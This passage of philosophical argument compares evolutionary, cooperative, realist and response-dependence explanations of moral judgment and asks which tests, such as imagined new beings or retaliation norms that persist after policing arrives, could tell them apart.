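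The second environment would be more informative because it would separate cooperative function from evolved response. No such beings are known. Chimpanzees seem to treat another's help as a reason to help in return, but they share most of our evolutionary history. Bees cooperate, but without making moral judgments.

A more practical test is to follow norms whose circumstances have changed. Approval of retaliation should persist long after effective policing arrives if an evolved response sustains it, but should fade as people come to rely on the police if its cooperative function sustains it. This test still can't separate the cooperative explanation from the view of a naturalist who identifies wrongness with harm to cooperation. For that naturalist, the two rows of the table are a single explanation, so their predictions are the same throughout.

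The prediction in the first row is hard to refute, because it holds only if the new beings can detect the moral property. If they disagreed with us, a realist could say that either they or we had failed to detect it. Realists can limit such replies by saying beforehand what it takes to detect the property, as Huemer does when he describes how reformers overcome bias.

No environment could separate the evolved-response account from response-dependence, because both explain people's judgments by the same human dispositions. They disagree only about whether those dispositions make the judgments true.
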